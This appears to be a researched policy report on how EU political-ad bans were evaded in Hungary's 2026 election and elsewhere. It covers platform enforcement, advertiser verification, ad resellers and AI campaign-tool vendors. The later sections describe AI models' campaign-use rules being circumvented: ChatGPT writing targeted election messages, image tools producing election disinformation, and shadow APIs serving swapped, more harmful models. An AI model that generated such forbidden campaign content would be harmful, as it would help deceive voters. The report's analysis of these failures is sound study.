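Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 was the first big test of the bans. Fidesz, the party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, had governed for 16 years and dominated online advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers spent about €10.6 million on political ads on Google and Meta in Hungary, and government-linked advertisers paid 87% of it. *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025), by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, shows that spending rose steeply as the cut-off for political ads approached.

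Most of this advertising then disappeared. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), a review for Political Capital of the first ten weeks of the ban, found that most of the major political advertisers either had no active ads or ran much less political ones. Many parties, politicians and allied groups that had spent heavily no longer advertised at all.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, followed the change in Hungary in three briefs for the European Commission, starting with *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025). The second brief (March 2026) covers the Facebook pages of 407 politicians and organisations linked to Fidesz, its main challenger Tisza or the smaller Democratic Coalition. These pages launched 457 ads between 1 January and 11 February 2026. Of these, 456 came from 20 of the 174 Fidesz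 pages and one came from the Democratic Coalition, while Tisza ran none.

The bans excluded most political customers, largely because those customers stopped trying to buy ads. The bans affected parties unevenly. Before the ban, Tisza had spent only about €130,000 on Meta ads in nine months, so it had less paid reach to lose, but it gave up all of it while some of its opponents kept buying ads.

### The ads that got through

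Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) describes the most direct evasion. Political Capital looked up all 106 Fidesz constituency candidates in Meta's ad library and found that 14 had placed 181 ads between 1 and 25 January. Meta classed 19 as political and took them down, but the other 162 ran.

Lakmusz's reporter saw no consistent difference between the ads Meta removed and those it left up. Meta removed an ad by one candidate, Zita Kelei, about a poll that predicted a Fidesz victory. Six days later she advertised another poll summary, which stayed up. Other ads had little to do with the election. Zsolt Papp, who was also president of the national chamber of agriculture, paid to promote a salt cave in the town of Hajdúnánás.

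Whether the salt cave ad broke Meta's rule depends on which language version one reads. Liberties compared the two and found that the English covers any ad by, for or about a candidate, while the Hungarian seems to cover a candidate's ad only if the ad also tries to influence the election. Liberties thinks this could be a translation error, but notes that the narrower reading fits what Meta did in Hungary. The Hungarian version is much harder to enforce because Meta has to judge the ad's message, not just identify the customer. The narrower wording also means that some of the 162 ads may not have broken the rule as Hungarian advertisers understood it.

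Candidates also appeared on pages that did not carry their names. Three new Facebook pages presented themselves as lifestyle, entertainment or regional news outlets and promoted short videos of Bence Tuzson, the justice minister and a Fidesz candidate. They ran 1,257 ads in under four months, and Meta classed 45 of them as political.

The most successful advertiser after the ban was the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group close to the government that was founded in November 2024. Hunyadi and colleagues checked every ad it had placed since 10 October. By early December it had run 76 ads for eight AI-generated videos. One was a cartoon in which a fox warns animals on the banks of the Tisza river about a coming property tax. Another showed Péter Magyar, the leader of the Tisza party, raving in a straitjacket.

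Meta removed 47 of the 76 ads, but 18 of the removed ads had already run for at least a week. NEM had run one video as 30 ads that differed only in target audience, and Meta classed 21 of them as political and nine as not. The most popular video had 28 million views, including repeat views by the same people, in a country of fewer than ten million. NEM had launched 183 ads and spent at least €200,000 by late March, according to Liberties' third brief (April 2026).

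| Advertiser | Ads launched | Ads | Share Meta classed as political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting Tuzson | 9 October to 26 January | 1,257 | 4% |
| 14 Fidesz candidates | 1 to 25 January | 181 | 10% |
| 20 Fidesz pages, as of 13 February | 1 January to 11 February | 456 | 31% |
| The same 20 pages, as of 16 February | 1 January to 11 February | 456 | 71% |
| NEM, as of 4 December | From 10 October | 76 | 62% |
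| NEM, as of late March | From October | 183 | 84% |

The shares of ads that Meta labeled are hard to compare because many labels came late. For the same 456 ads, Meta's labeling looks like a failure if measured on one Friday and a fair success if measured the following Monday. The share rose within a week of Lakmusz's article about the candidates, but there is no proof that the article caused the increase. A high final share also gives little indication of how many people saw the ads before Meta labeled them.

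Government-linked advertisers spent about €1 million a month before the ban, while NEM, the largest known evader of the ban, spent at least €200,000 in almost six months. The true gap is smaller by an unknown amount, because Meta publishes spending only for ads it recognises as political.

### Government notices and recruitment drives

Some of the advertising came from the state. In October 2025 the Hungarian government advertised its "National Consultation", a questionnaire it sent to every household. Hunyadi and colleagues regard these questionnaires as push polls, which use loaded questions to spread a message, and Orbán had described the consultation as a way to mobilise Fidesz supporters. Street posters for it attacked "Brussels' puppets" and showed the face of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The Meta ads made the same claim about taxes as the posters but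 left out her face. Google approved an ad from the prime minister's office that read "The West's puppets want to raise taxes".

The EU regulation exempts only neutral government information, so a company has to judge a government's motives before it can refuse one of its ads. Both companies let these ads through. A content filter can detect the face, and the government lost little by dropping it, much as American advertisers once lost little by dropping the words "vote for".

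Fidesz also advertised for members of its Digital Civic Circles, online groups set up to spread its posts. Telex's *Despite ban, Fidesz still freely advertises on Facebook* (2025) reported that the groups had run 260 recruitment ads by 28 October and launched 230 more that afternoon. Many of the ads led to forms that collected personal data. Neither Meta nor Google treated the ads as political, so a party could still use them to build a mailing list despite the bans on political ads.

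Besides missing new ads, Google moved 60 to 70% of the past year's ads by several major Hungarian parties out of the political category after its ban began, and into headings such as "Business & Industrial" or "Home & Garden". Hunyadi and colleagues suggest that Google may have deliberately narrowed the political category, or that its software may handle Hungarian poorly. Either way, the number of political ads in Google's records fell even though the ads themselves had not changed.

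### Four anonymous pages in one constituency

Voltsichina and colleagues studied the hardest cases, in which nobody knows who paid. "Dog Adventures", the page that kept relaunching the same five videos, was one of four anonymous pages aimed at Tuzson's constituency of about 76,000 registered voters. All four appeared within four months of the election and advertised AI-generated videos. Together they ran 662 ads.

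| Page | Ads | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 379 | Realistic scenes of soldiers dying |
| Dog Adventures | 121 | Cartoons for a small satirical party and against Tisza |
| Not Our Way | 112 | Realistic war scenes, several of them identical to Not Our War's |
| For a Clean Future! | 50 | Realistic depictions of two local candidates |

Of the four pages, For a Clean Future! most resembles the kind of fake that voters are usually warned about. It copied the Democratic Coalition's branding and used lifelike synthetic versions of that party's local candidate and the Tisza candidate, praising the first and attacking the second. The Democratic Coalition disowned the page. The researchers think the most plausible aim was to split the opposition vote, but they do not claim that one operator ran all four pages.

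Meta removed a growing share of Not Our War's ads. It removed 1 of the 70 launched in January, 175 of the 233 launched in February and 65 of the 76 launched in March. The operators adapted each time, as they did with a video about a young father who is conscripted and killed. Meta removed five of the ten ads that used the video for violence within four days and left the other five running for more than two weeks. The operators then replaced the opening scene, a helicopter being shot down, with an ultrasound scan of the unborn child. When Meta began removing the video as political, which no edit could fix, they went back to the original cut and kept relaunching it.

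Another war video moved from page to page. Meta finished removing ten ads for it on 28 February. That same day, a page called Not Our Way, created the day before, launched a new ad with the same video. The ad ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. A single Dog Adventures ad reached 158,687 accounts. These figures count accounts rather than local voters, and Meta infers where users live. They still suggest that one ad left running could reach an audience the size of the constituency.

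Voltsichina and colleagues conclude that enforcement raised the cost of the operation without stopping it. A bar on using Meta's AI tools for political ads would have affected these operators only if they had used those tools and Meta had recognised the ads as political before the videos were finished.

### How much of the lost reach came back

Fidesz also prepared ways to reach voters without ads. Before the ban, it launched "Fight Club", an online network that grew to about 60,000 members, who reacted to and shared posts on instruction. Journalists at Telex uncovered around 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked posts by Fidesz politicians. Someone also offered to buy about 50 popular Instagram meme accounts for up to €10,000 each, and several of the owners suspected a plan to turn the accounts into political outlets.

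Payments to influencers are harder to trace. Pro-government influencers travelled with Orbán to a European Council meeting in December 2025 and published posts that matched the government's priorities. Liberties also cites reports of offers of payment to small creators on TikTok. In January, the account of a civil association founded by a Fidesz candidate ran her video as a paid promotion on TikTok, where it reached more than 200,000 users. The EU regulation requires a public archive of online political ads, but Liberties expects the archive to omit paid influencers' posts when the platform isn't paid to spread them.

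Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) gives the best available hint about k. It found that Fight Club and the Digital Civic Circles raised the reach of Fidesz posts only modestly, and that paid ads had reached far more people. NEM's AI videos show a similar pattern. One that it did not advertise got 28,000 views, while the eight that it advertised got between 121,000 and 28 million. This comparison rests on a single unadvertised video, and NEM may have chosen not to advertise it because it thought the video was weak. But even the least-viewed advertised video got more than four times as many views, which suggests that free posting was a poor substitute for ads.

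Observers disagree about the bans' net effect. Liberties concluded that the bans did not reduce attempts to influence voters online but pushed them into less visible forms. Journalists at Lakmusz think the bans did more good than harm because they disrupted Fidesz's propaganda machine, according to a University of Technology Sydney newsletter (UTS, 2026). They can both be right, since the first claim is about attempts and the second is mostly about reach. Testing the effect on manipulation would require counts of deceptive messages before and after the bans, which neither side has.

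Tisza won Hungary's election by a historic margin and Fidesz took 36% of the vote, but the ad ban is only one of many possible reasons the government's campaign failed. Teczár (2026) interviewed two Hungarian media researchers about that failure in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*. Who Targets Me had predicted that without ads, algorithms would favour Orbán's message and leave the opposition less able to answer. But posts by Tisza candidates drew twice as many reactions as those by Fidesz candidates, who had more followers. Voters' readiness for a change of government may explain this better than any platform rule.

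Most of the Hungarian evidence comes from a few connected groups. Political Capital and Lakmusz belong to the same EU-funded observatory, Krekó co-wrote both The Houdini Ads and the study of the four pages, and Liberties mostly compiled its briefs from their work and from Hungarian news reports. These groups campaign for transparency as well as doing research, and they want the Commission to act. Readers can check their counts by looking up the ads, but the groups began with politicians, proxies and pages they already suspected, so every figure above leaves out operations that drew nobody's attention.

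### Checking the ad or the advertiser

Before Cyprus's parliamentary election of 24 May 2026, Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou of the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) took the official list of 753 candidates and searched the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for their names and parties. Because they started from the full list, their results depend less on whom they suspected, but the search still misses ads that name no candidate or party.

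At least 2,457 political ads passed Meta's checks, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. One candidate went on advertising after 19 violations. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political and reviewed its content, but did not check whether the buyer was standing for election. That check would have been simple because the list of candidates was public. Liberties argues that Meta could also have blocked many candidates' pages in Hungary, because those candidates had verified themselves with the company before the ban.

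Google checked advertisers' identities at the account level. In Cyprus, the researchers found only one advertiser that had broken Google's ban, with 15 ads filed under "Arts & Entertainment" or "Jobs & Education". This is the best evidence so far that restricting access by customer category can work when the seller checks who the customer is.

Outsiders find fewer of Google's failures because Google removes banned ads from its public archive when it stops them, and the archive has no keyword search. Checking a customer's identity also helps only if the company has decided that the customer is political. In Hungary, Google knew that the prime minister's office was the advertiser and still let its ads run as non-political. The 15 reported ads that it left up were for another government campaign, the "National Petition".

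TikTok did worse than either. The Cypriot researchers identified 887 political ads from 67 advertisers, covering all 15 registered parties. TikTok removed only one between the day the EU regulation began to apply and 16 May.

Checks on candidates also don't stop buyers who hide their names. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five anonymous operations that ran more than 450 ads in the last weeks of the campaign. Some opened new accounts after a platform acted against their first ones. One spread invented poll results in the days before the vote, when Cypriot law forbids publishing any polls. Unlike the ads from candidates' own accounts, these were plainly political manipulation.

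The platforms acted quickly when someone pressed them. In the 30 hours after the researchers met Meta through an EU system for reporting election problems, 687 takedown notices were recorded, while the previous high was four in one day. TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of its meeting. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* found that direct contact sped up the response far more than ordinary reports did. In Hungary, Meta removed 61% of the ads that Political Capital reported, usually within a day.

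The speed suggests that Meta could have recognised many of these ads earlier. It also means that much of the enforcement depended on outsiders. Two people each spent about a month on the Cypriot project, some of it unpaid, and no platform contributed money. A small country without such volunteers would presumably see fewer removals and have nobody tracking the ads that stayed up.

There is less evidence from other countries, but it is similar. University of Amsterdam researchers read about 7,000 Dutch ads before the March 2026 local elections and found more than 500 from parties or candidates, according to Dutch News. Many stayed online for almost a week. Meta said it had acted against some of the ads and was investigating. In Malta, MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) also noted political ads that broke the platforms' rules. Like the earlier audits, these counts leave out ads that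 the platforms rejected before publication.

### What researchers, charities and small parties lost

The bans made political advertising harder to study as well as harder to buy. Google closed its archive of European political ads, and its records now show some ads that ran after its ban began on 22 September as having ended that day. Meta merged its political archive into its general one, where ads it fails to recognise as political carry no spending data, so researchers have the least information about the advertisers who best evade the ban.

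AlgoSoc noted that the European Commission planned to open the law's central archive of online political ads in April 2026 at the earliest, six months after the platforms withdrew. In mid-April, Liberties was still urging the Commission to build it quickly. In the meantime, the Dutch advertising industry ran a portal where campaigns described their own ads. Of the 65 campaigns on it before the October 2025 election, only 43 said which media they had used. The other 22 included the largest, a €2.4 million campaign by the liberal party D66.

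Washington State could take the platforms to court, but Hungary had no body to enforce the EU regulation. When a media watchdog asked the justice ministry which body would do so, the ministry answered that it "does not process data" on this. An advertiser who ran an undeclared political ad could therefore break both Meta's rule and EU law and risk little more than having the ad taken down.

The losses also affected organisations that were not campaigning. Meta's ban covers social issues as well as elections, which is more than the regulation requires. Faktograf, the Croatian fact-checking outlet whose ads Meta at first refused, told SEE Check that most of its ads on Croatian and European politics later ran without trouble. Its ads about Donald Trump still had problems, including all those for articles on his threats towards Greenland.

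Who Targets Me wrote in the summer of 2025 that European charities spent millions of euros a year on Meta ads to find donors, and that organisations such as Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross could not replace that income in time. It also warned that Meta would mistakenly block ordinary ads from musicians, authors and solar panel installers. These were forecasts made before anyone could measure the effect, by a group whose own work depends on political ad data.

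The effect of the bans on a party depends on its size. AlgoSoc found that centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta in eight of ten EU countries, so the bans took the most advertising from the parties with the most money. But small parties used ads to reach specific groups, which free posts do badly. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) reports that Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, paid Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music and Turkish television dramas. Candidates for mayor have a similar problem, because the algorithm may show their unpaid posts mostly to people in other towns.

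The Dutch campaign also involved a far-right Facebook page that no ad ban could have stopped. The page published racist AI-generated images and attacks on politicians, and by AlgoSoc's count it drew more total engagement than any national politician's page. Journalists at the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer then discovered that two members of parliament were running it.

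## Advertiser verification, agencies and resellers

Checking advertisers' identities seems to have helped Google enforce its ban on political ads in Cyprus. But an identity check only ties an account to a person or company, and political manipulation often depends on who pays or directs that person or company.

### What a political advertiser has to prove

In most countries, anyone can advertise on Facebook or Instagram after opening a user account, which requires a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. Political advertisers have to do more. During the 2016 US election, Russian buyers posed as American activists, and some paid in roubles. In 2018 Facebook began to require an identity document and a confirmed US address from anyone placing political ads, according to a Reuters story that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Buyers also had to submit the name that would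 follow "Paid for by" in the disclaimer.

| What the buyer supplies | What Meta can learn from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details, name and birthdate | Someone controls the account | Whether the name is real |
| Identity document | A real person is placing the ads | Whether that person acts for somebody else |
| US address | The person has a link to the country | Where the money comes from |
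| Name for the disclaimer | Which sponsor viewers will see | Whether that sponsor agreed, and who finances it |

Suppose a drug company gives $5 million to a new group called Patients First, and the group's treasurer buys the ads. She has a valid driving licence and a home in Ohio, and the disclaimer correctly names Patients First. She answers every question truthfully, yet neither Meta nor the voters learn about the drug company. After *NAB v. FCC*, American broadcasters can miss the original funder in the same way.

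The check still has some value because it gives investigators a real person to question, and a foreign operator without American papers has to recruit someone who has them.

### One hundred senators

In 2018 Facebook did not reliably check the sponsor's name either. Shortly before that year's midterms, VICE News applied for disclaimers in the names of all 100 sitting US senators for *We posed as 100 senators to run ads on Facebook* (2018), using ten empty pages for invented groups such as "Ninja Turtles PAC". Facebook approved all 100 applications, usually within minutes. It required a picture of a driving licence and the last four digits of a social security number, so it had proof of who was applying but still let that person name a senator as the sponsor.

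A week earlier, Facebook had approved disclaimers naming Vice President Mike Pence and the Islamic State group but refused one naming Hillary Clinton. In the larger test, it refused only the disclaimer naming Mark Zuckerberg. It may have been blocking a short list of names without checking whether applicants had any connection to the sponsors they named.

The reporters bought no ads, so the test does not show whether Facebook would have stopped the ads themselves. Facebook admitted that it should not have approved the disclaimers. Rob Leathern, then a director of product management, argued that the public archive would let outsiders hold advertisers to account. That defence is reasonable when an ad falsely names a senator, whose staff would probably notice and complain, but a group that does not exist has no staff to do this.

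Senators Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar wrote to Zuckerberg that week. According to *Warner, Klobuchar Urge Zuckerberg to Address Loopholes in Facebook’s Ads Transparency Tool* (2018), a statement from Warner's office, Facebook had verified the reporters' identities and addresses, but once they had passed that check they could lie about who was paying. The statement also cited ProPublica's reporting on companies that hid their sponsorship of Facebook ads.

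Meta now requires the disclaimer to be "verified", which should make it harder to use a senator's name without permission. The change doesn't affect Patients First, which would be giving its real name.

### Compulsory checks in Taiwan and Singapore

The best evidence on verification at scale comes from internal Meta documents about scams, which Reuters described in a series of stories in late 2025 (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). They cover fraud, illegal gambling and banned goods, so they are evidence about political ads only by analogy. The analogy is closest for undeclared political ads, because a buyer who does not declare an ad as political avoids the political checks and gets onto the platform the same way a scammer does.

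Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, who extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. The regulators told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

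In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads impersonating people by 94%. Those figures cover only particular kinds of scam, and the ministry credited a whole set of measures. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of identity checks alone, though 29% is the top of a range.

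The effect was modest partly because scammers can pass the check. Before the new rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan broke the company's rules on deception or banned products. Verified advertisers produced about a third of this advertising, and unverified advertisers produced the rest.

Many of the blocked ads also moved to other countries. Scammers often target several countries in one campaign, and when they could no longer reach Taiwan, Meta's software spent their budgets on users in the remaining countries. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted" and noted that the harm would move too. In another analysis, staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would mostly relocate scams. The published documents give no figure for how much harm moved, so nobody can work out the net reduction worldwide.

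Election manipulation would probably move in a different direction. An ad attacking a Taiwanese candidate is worth little to its sponsor if Meta shows it in Brazil, so a political buyer who fails a check is more likely to look for another account, another platform or an influencer. A scam also has to earn back the cost of its ads, so higher ad prices drive some scammers out of business, but a political sponsor expects no such return. For both reasons, the 29% figure may be too optimistic for determined political operators.

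### Why Meta did not check everyone

Meta staff knew that identity checks worked to some degree, and they believed the company could start verifying all advertisers in any country within six weeks. They estimated the cost at about $2 billion, plus the loss of up to 4.8% of total revenue from advertisers who would not pass. The company decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. An outside firm that works with Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company turned the firm down because its process was too slow.

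Verified advertisers accounted for 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024, and Stone put the later figure at 70%. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. These figures are not directly comparable because Meta measures revenue and Google counts advertisers. However, an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

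The documents also give a reason for caution about counts based on Meta's ad library. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory, and its staff noticed that Japanese officials were searching the library for scams. Staff identified the most popular search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found, to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later compiled similar keyword lists for other countries. Stone replied that users benefit because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram.

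Both can be true, but a keyword search would then make the whole platform look cleaner than it is. Audits that follow a fixed list of pages or candidates are less affected by this problem. Reuters reported the practice for scam searches, not political ones.

### Agencies and lent accounts

Meta often sells advertising through resellers instead of dealing directly with the advertiser. Chinese businesses cannot readily use Facebook at home, so Meta sells most of its advertising there through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. These agencies run clients' ads on their own "agency accounts" and may share those accounts with smaller agencies that have their own clients, so there may be two firms between Meta and the person who wrote an ad.

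Meta's software often shuts down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as it flags it, but a flagged ad from a top agency's account stays up until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers to reach a very large audience. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study the Chinese market, concluded that the system was impossible to police closely. It also reported that some advertisers used AI to produce fake papers in case Meta asked for proof of identity.

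Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the arrangement under his own name in November 2025. He told three smaller agencies that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules, and all three agreed to work with him for a fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending. He asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, and his ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil before he stopped. Meta's system did not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, where verification is compulsory, so the legal requirement worked even on a borrowed account.

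Meta's Advantage+ AI tools also offered him ten new versions of his ad, some with AI-generated people, and text promising steady income from a "proven system". He declined them. Meta had no direct relationship with him, and would have none with a political consultant using a borrowed account, so it could not easily block either from these tools.

Much of the problem came through these intermediaries. In 2024 Meta estimated that 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut that to 9% in six months, and then Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. In one sample from spring 2025, 800 accounts had placed $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and more than 75% of that spending came from accounts with agency protections. Staff decided not to penalise the agencies because doing so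 would reduce revenue too much.

Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, that it had cut ties with some agencies, and that it paid lower commissions to those that brought in too many bad ads. Stone also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

Checking Beijing Tengze Technology's papers would not have solved this either. The company was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, and Meta found that more than half of the company's ads were deceptive. Reuters visited the firm's listed address and found a residential street in a mountain town, with no headquarters there.

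Leathern, who had defended Facebook's disclaimers in 2018 and left the company in 2020, told Fortune (2025) that platforms should measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the worst agencies. Platforms could do this without knowing every client, and agencies, the only ones who meet the clients, would have a reason to check them. This would work less well against political fronts, whose ads may not visibly break any rule.

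### Campaign software built on general models

Companies that sell AI models also have intermediaries. A software firm can pay for access to a general model, add menus and instructions suited to political campaigns, and sell the result. The model's maker has the software firm as its customer and may never learn which campaigns use the product.

BattlegroundAI, a start-up in Denver, is the best documented example. It writes ad copy for progressive campaigns and had about 60 clients in August 2024. WIRED's *‘Hundreds of Ads in Minutes’* reported that the start-up's users chose among five language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, then set the tone, audience and number of versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules barred this use at the time, but WIRED reported no objection from either company. BattlegroundAI's chief executive, Maya Hutchinson, said that people in the campaigns review all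 copy before using it.

BattlegroundAI also shows that a vendor can know its customers much better than the model's maker does. It applied its own partisan restriction by customer category, accepting progressive campaigns and turning away others.

Other vendors do not name their models publicly. Quiller sells AI-written fundraising emails to campaigns and launched with $1.2 million from investors, according to MarTech Series. Programmagic turns a campaign's material into six display ads, and Campaigns & Elections' *The Startup Betting on an AI Advertising Tool For Politics* reported that the company planned to let agencies connect the tool to their own systems.

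Newer products talk to voters directly. IONCandidate, launched in June 2026, answers text messages in a candidate's voice, using a persona built from the campaign's platform, the candidate's voting record and approved messages (Mitchell, 2026, *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*). It passes sensitive messages on. Its maker, aKillion, also lets clients run their own language models or bots. The company's chief executive told WNYC that many of its clients were running for office (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

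A model's maker may learn about products built on its model only from their advertising. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI intervened in 2023 over how FiscalNote, a Washington company, had described a plan to use ChatGPT with VoterVoice, its service for sending mass messages to elected officials. OpenAI might not have noticed a vendor that marketed itself less openly.

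### OpenAI's approval rule

According to its changelog, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022. Until shortly before then, developers also had to wait for approval. OpenAI then dropped registration and relied on monitoring for violations.

OpenAI reinstated prior approval on 20 November 2026, but only for some intermediaries. Anyone who runs a service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" must first get OpenAI's review and approval. The requirement mainly targets model routers, which pass a customer's requests to one of several models, and AI gateways, which sit between a customer's software and the models it uses. An application that uses an OpenAI model only for its own features does not need approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out that the ban on campaigning still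 applies to such applications, because the exemption covers only the approval requirement.

OpenAI's *Business terms* already prohibited customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. The new rule sets conditions under which intermediaries can operate openly. According to Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), an approved partner must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. In Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentator interprets coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned by one service must not be able to continue on another.

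The table below applies the rule to the vendors described above. Its classifications are interpretations of the published text, since OpenAI has not ruled on any of these vendors. The last column assumes that the product runs on an OpenAI model.

| Product | Prior approval | OpenAI's campaign rule |
|---|---|---|
| BattlegroundAI, ad copy | Probably exempt, though users pick the model | Forbids many versions for different audiences, even with human review |
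| Quiller, fundraising emails | Exempt | Forbids campaign emails |
| Programmagic, display ads | Exempt | Probably forbids making sets of ads |
| IONCandidate, replies to voters | Exempt | Forbids public-facing campaign chatbots |
| aKillion's platform for clients' own models | Needed if clients reach an OpenAI model directly | Depends on what clients do |
| General router used by a campaign | Needed | Forbids scaled campaign messages |

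Nearly all specialised political vendors are exempt from the approval rule, so they do not have to tell OpenAI that they exist, even though the campaign rule forbids most of what they sell. The service most likely to need approval is a general router with thousands of unrelated customers, where politics may be a tiny part of the traffic.

OpenAI published the approval rule alongside new limits on using its models to train competing ones, and did not write it with elections in mind. A company that wanted to find political vendors could ask each developer to state whether its product serves campaigns, but a vendor whose product breaks the rules has little reason to say so.

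The rule could still help if a campaign used an approved router to produce 10,000 emails, because the router would have a duty to investigate and could see which account was responsible. The rule took effect 17 days after the US midterms, so there is no evidence yet of how well intermediaries carry out that duty.

### Unofficial resale

Many sellers of model access will probably never apply for approval. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in places where the makers do not offer them, without disclosing how they obtain it. The study began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences. Of the 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 had used at least one shadow API. A search for the same web addresses in other public code found 17 such services and 187 papers that had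 used them.

Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A company trying to trace a campaign through one of these sellers would often have no one to contact.

The buyer also knows little about which model is answering. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing the answers with the distinctive patterns of known models. Eleven failed, which suggests that the seller had substituted a different model. Measured harmfulness ranged from below the official model's level to nearly twice that level. A reseller's service may therefore answer requests that the maker's model would refuse, because it may be using a different model.

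Zhang and colleagues counted academic users, who, unlike campaigns, publish their code. Their study shows that a resale market exists and that academics use it, but not how often political operators do. Resellers attract customers partly through low prices. Huxiu reports that some Chinese resellers charge 5% to 30% of the official price. It names one service, b.ai, that had passed two million users while offering anonymous payment, and argues that the service must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. An operator who uses such a service to save money also avoids a customer restriction, even without intending to.

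### Looking behind the customer

Anthropic restricts access by a customer's ownership as well as its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that firms from countries Anthropic does not serve, such as China, had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The company now refuses any organisation that companies in those regions own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly, wherever the organisation operates. A policy update effective on 12 November 2026 clarified which people and businesses the regional limits cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

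Ad platforms' identity checks leave out this kind of question, and a company could ask it of political customers too. An ownership test would catch a "citizens' network" set up as a subsidiary of a mining company. It would miss Patients First, a non-profit with no shareholders that the drug company controls through a donation. To catch that group, the seller would have to ask where its money came from and be able to check the answer.

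## Tests and enforcement cases under AI companies' campaign rules

An AI company that cannot find out who finances a customer can still refuse a request or close an account. Tests and enforcement cases provide evidence of how well this works. In tests, researchers or the companies submit requests that the rules forbid and count the refusals. Enforcement cases describe what happened to a user after a company, reporter or regulator noticed them. Testers choose their own requests, and enforcement cases leave out everyone who was not noticed, so neither measures the share of real violations that a company stops.

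### ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024

The Washington Post ran the best-known early test in August 2023, five months after OpenAI banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the reporters asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both immediately. The first promised economic growth, jobs and a safe place for the family, and the second listed policies that help young people in cities.

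Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Post that the company did not want to accidentally block harmless work, such as disease prevention material or small-business marketing. This is hard to avoid, because a message urging women in their 40s to book a cancer screening differs from the Post's request by only a few words.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign or lobbying text. The rule also covered targeting, but the classifier would probably have missed the Post's requests because each asked for a single message.

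After OpenAI repeated its restrictions in January 2024, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to make personalised campaign ads in about five minutes. Both tests showed that a user could get forbidden messages from ChatGPT, but they did not measure how often it would have refused.

### Images and video

Tests of image and video tools have measured how often they produce deceptive content, but not how often they do campaign work. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave 40 prompts for election disinformation to each of four image generators. The tools produced misleading images in 41% of the 160 tests. The rate was 59% for prompts about voting itself, such as ballots thrown in a bin. One likely reason is that a filter can look for a politician's name, which a prompt for a picture of discarded ballots doesn't need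 to include.

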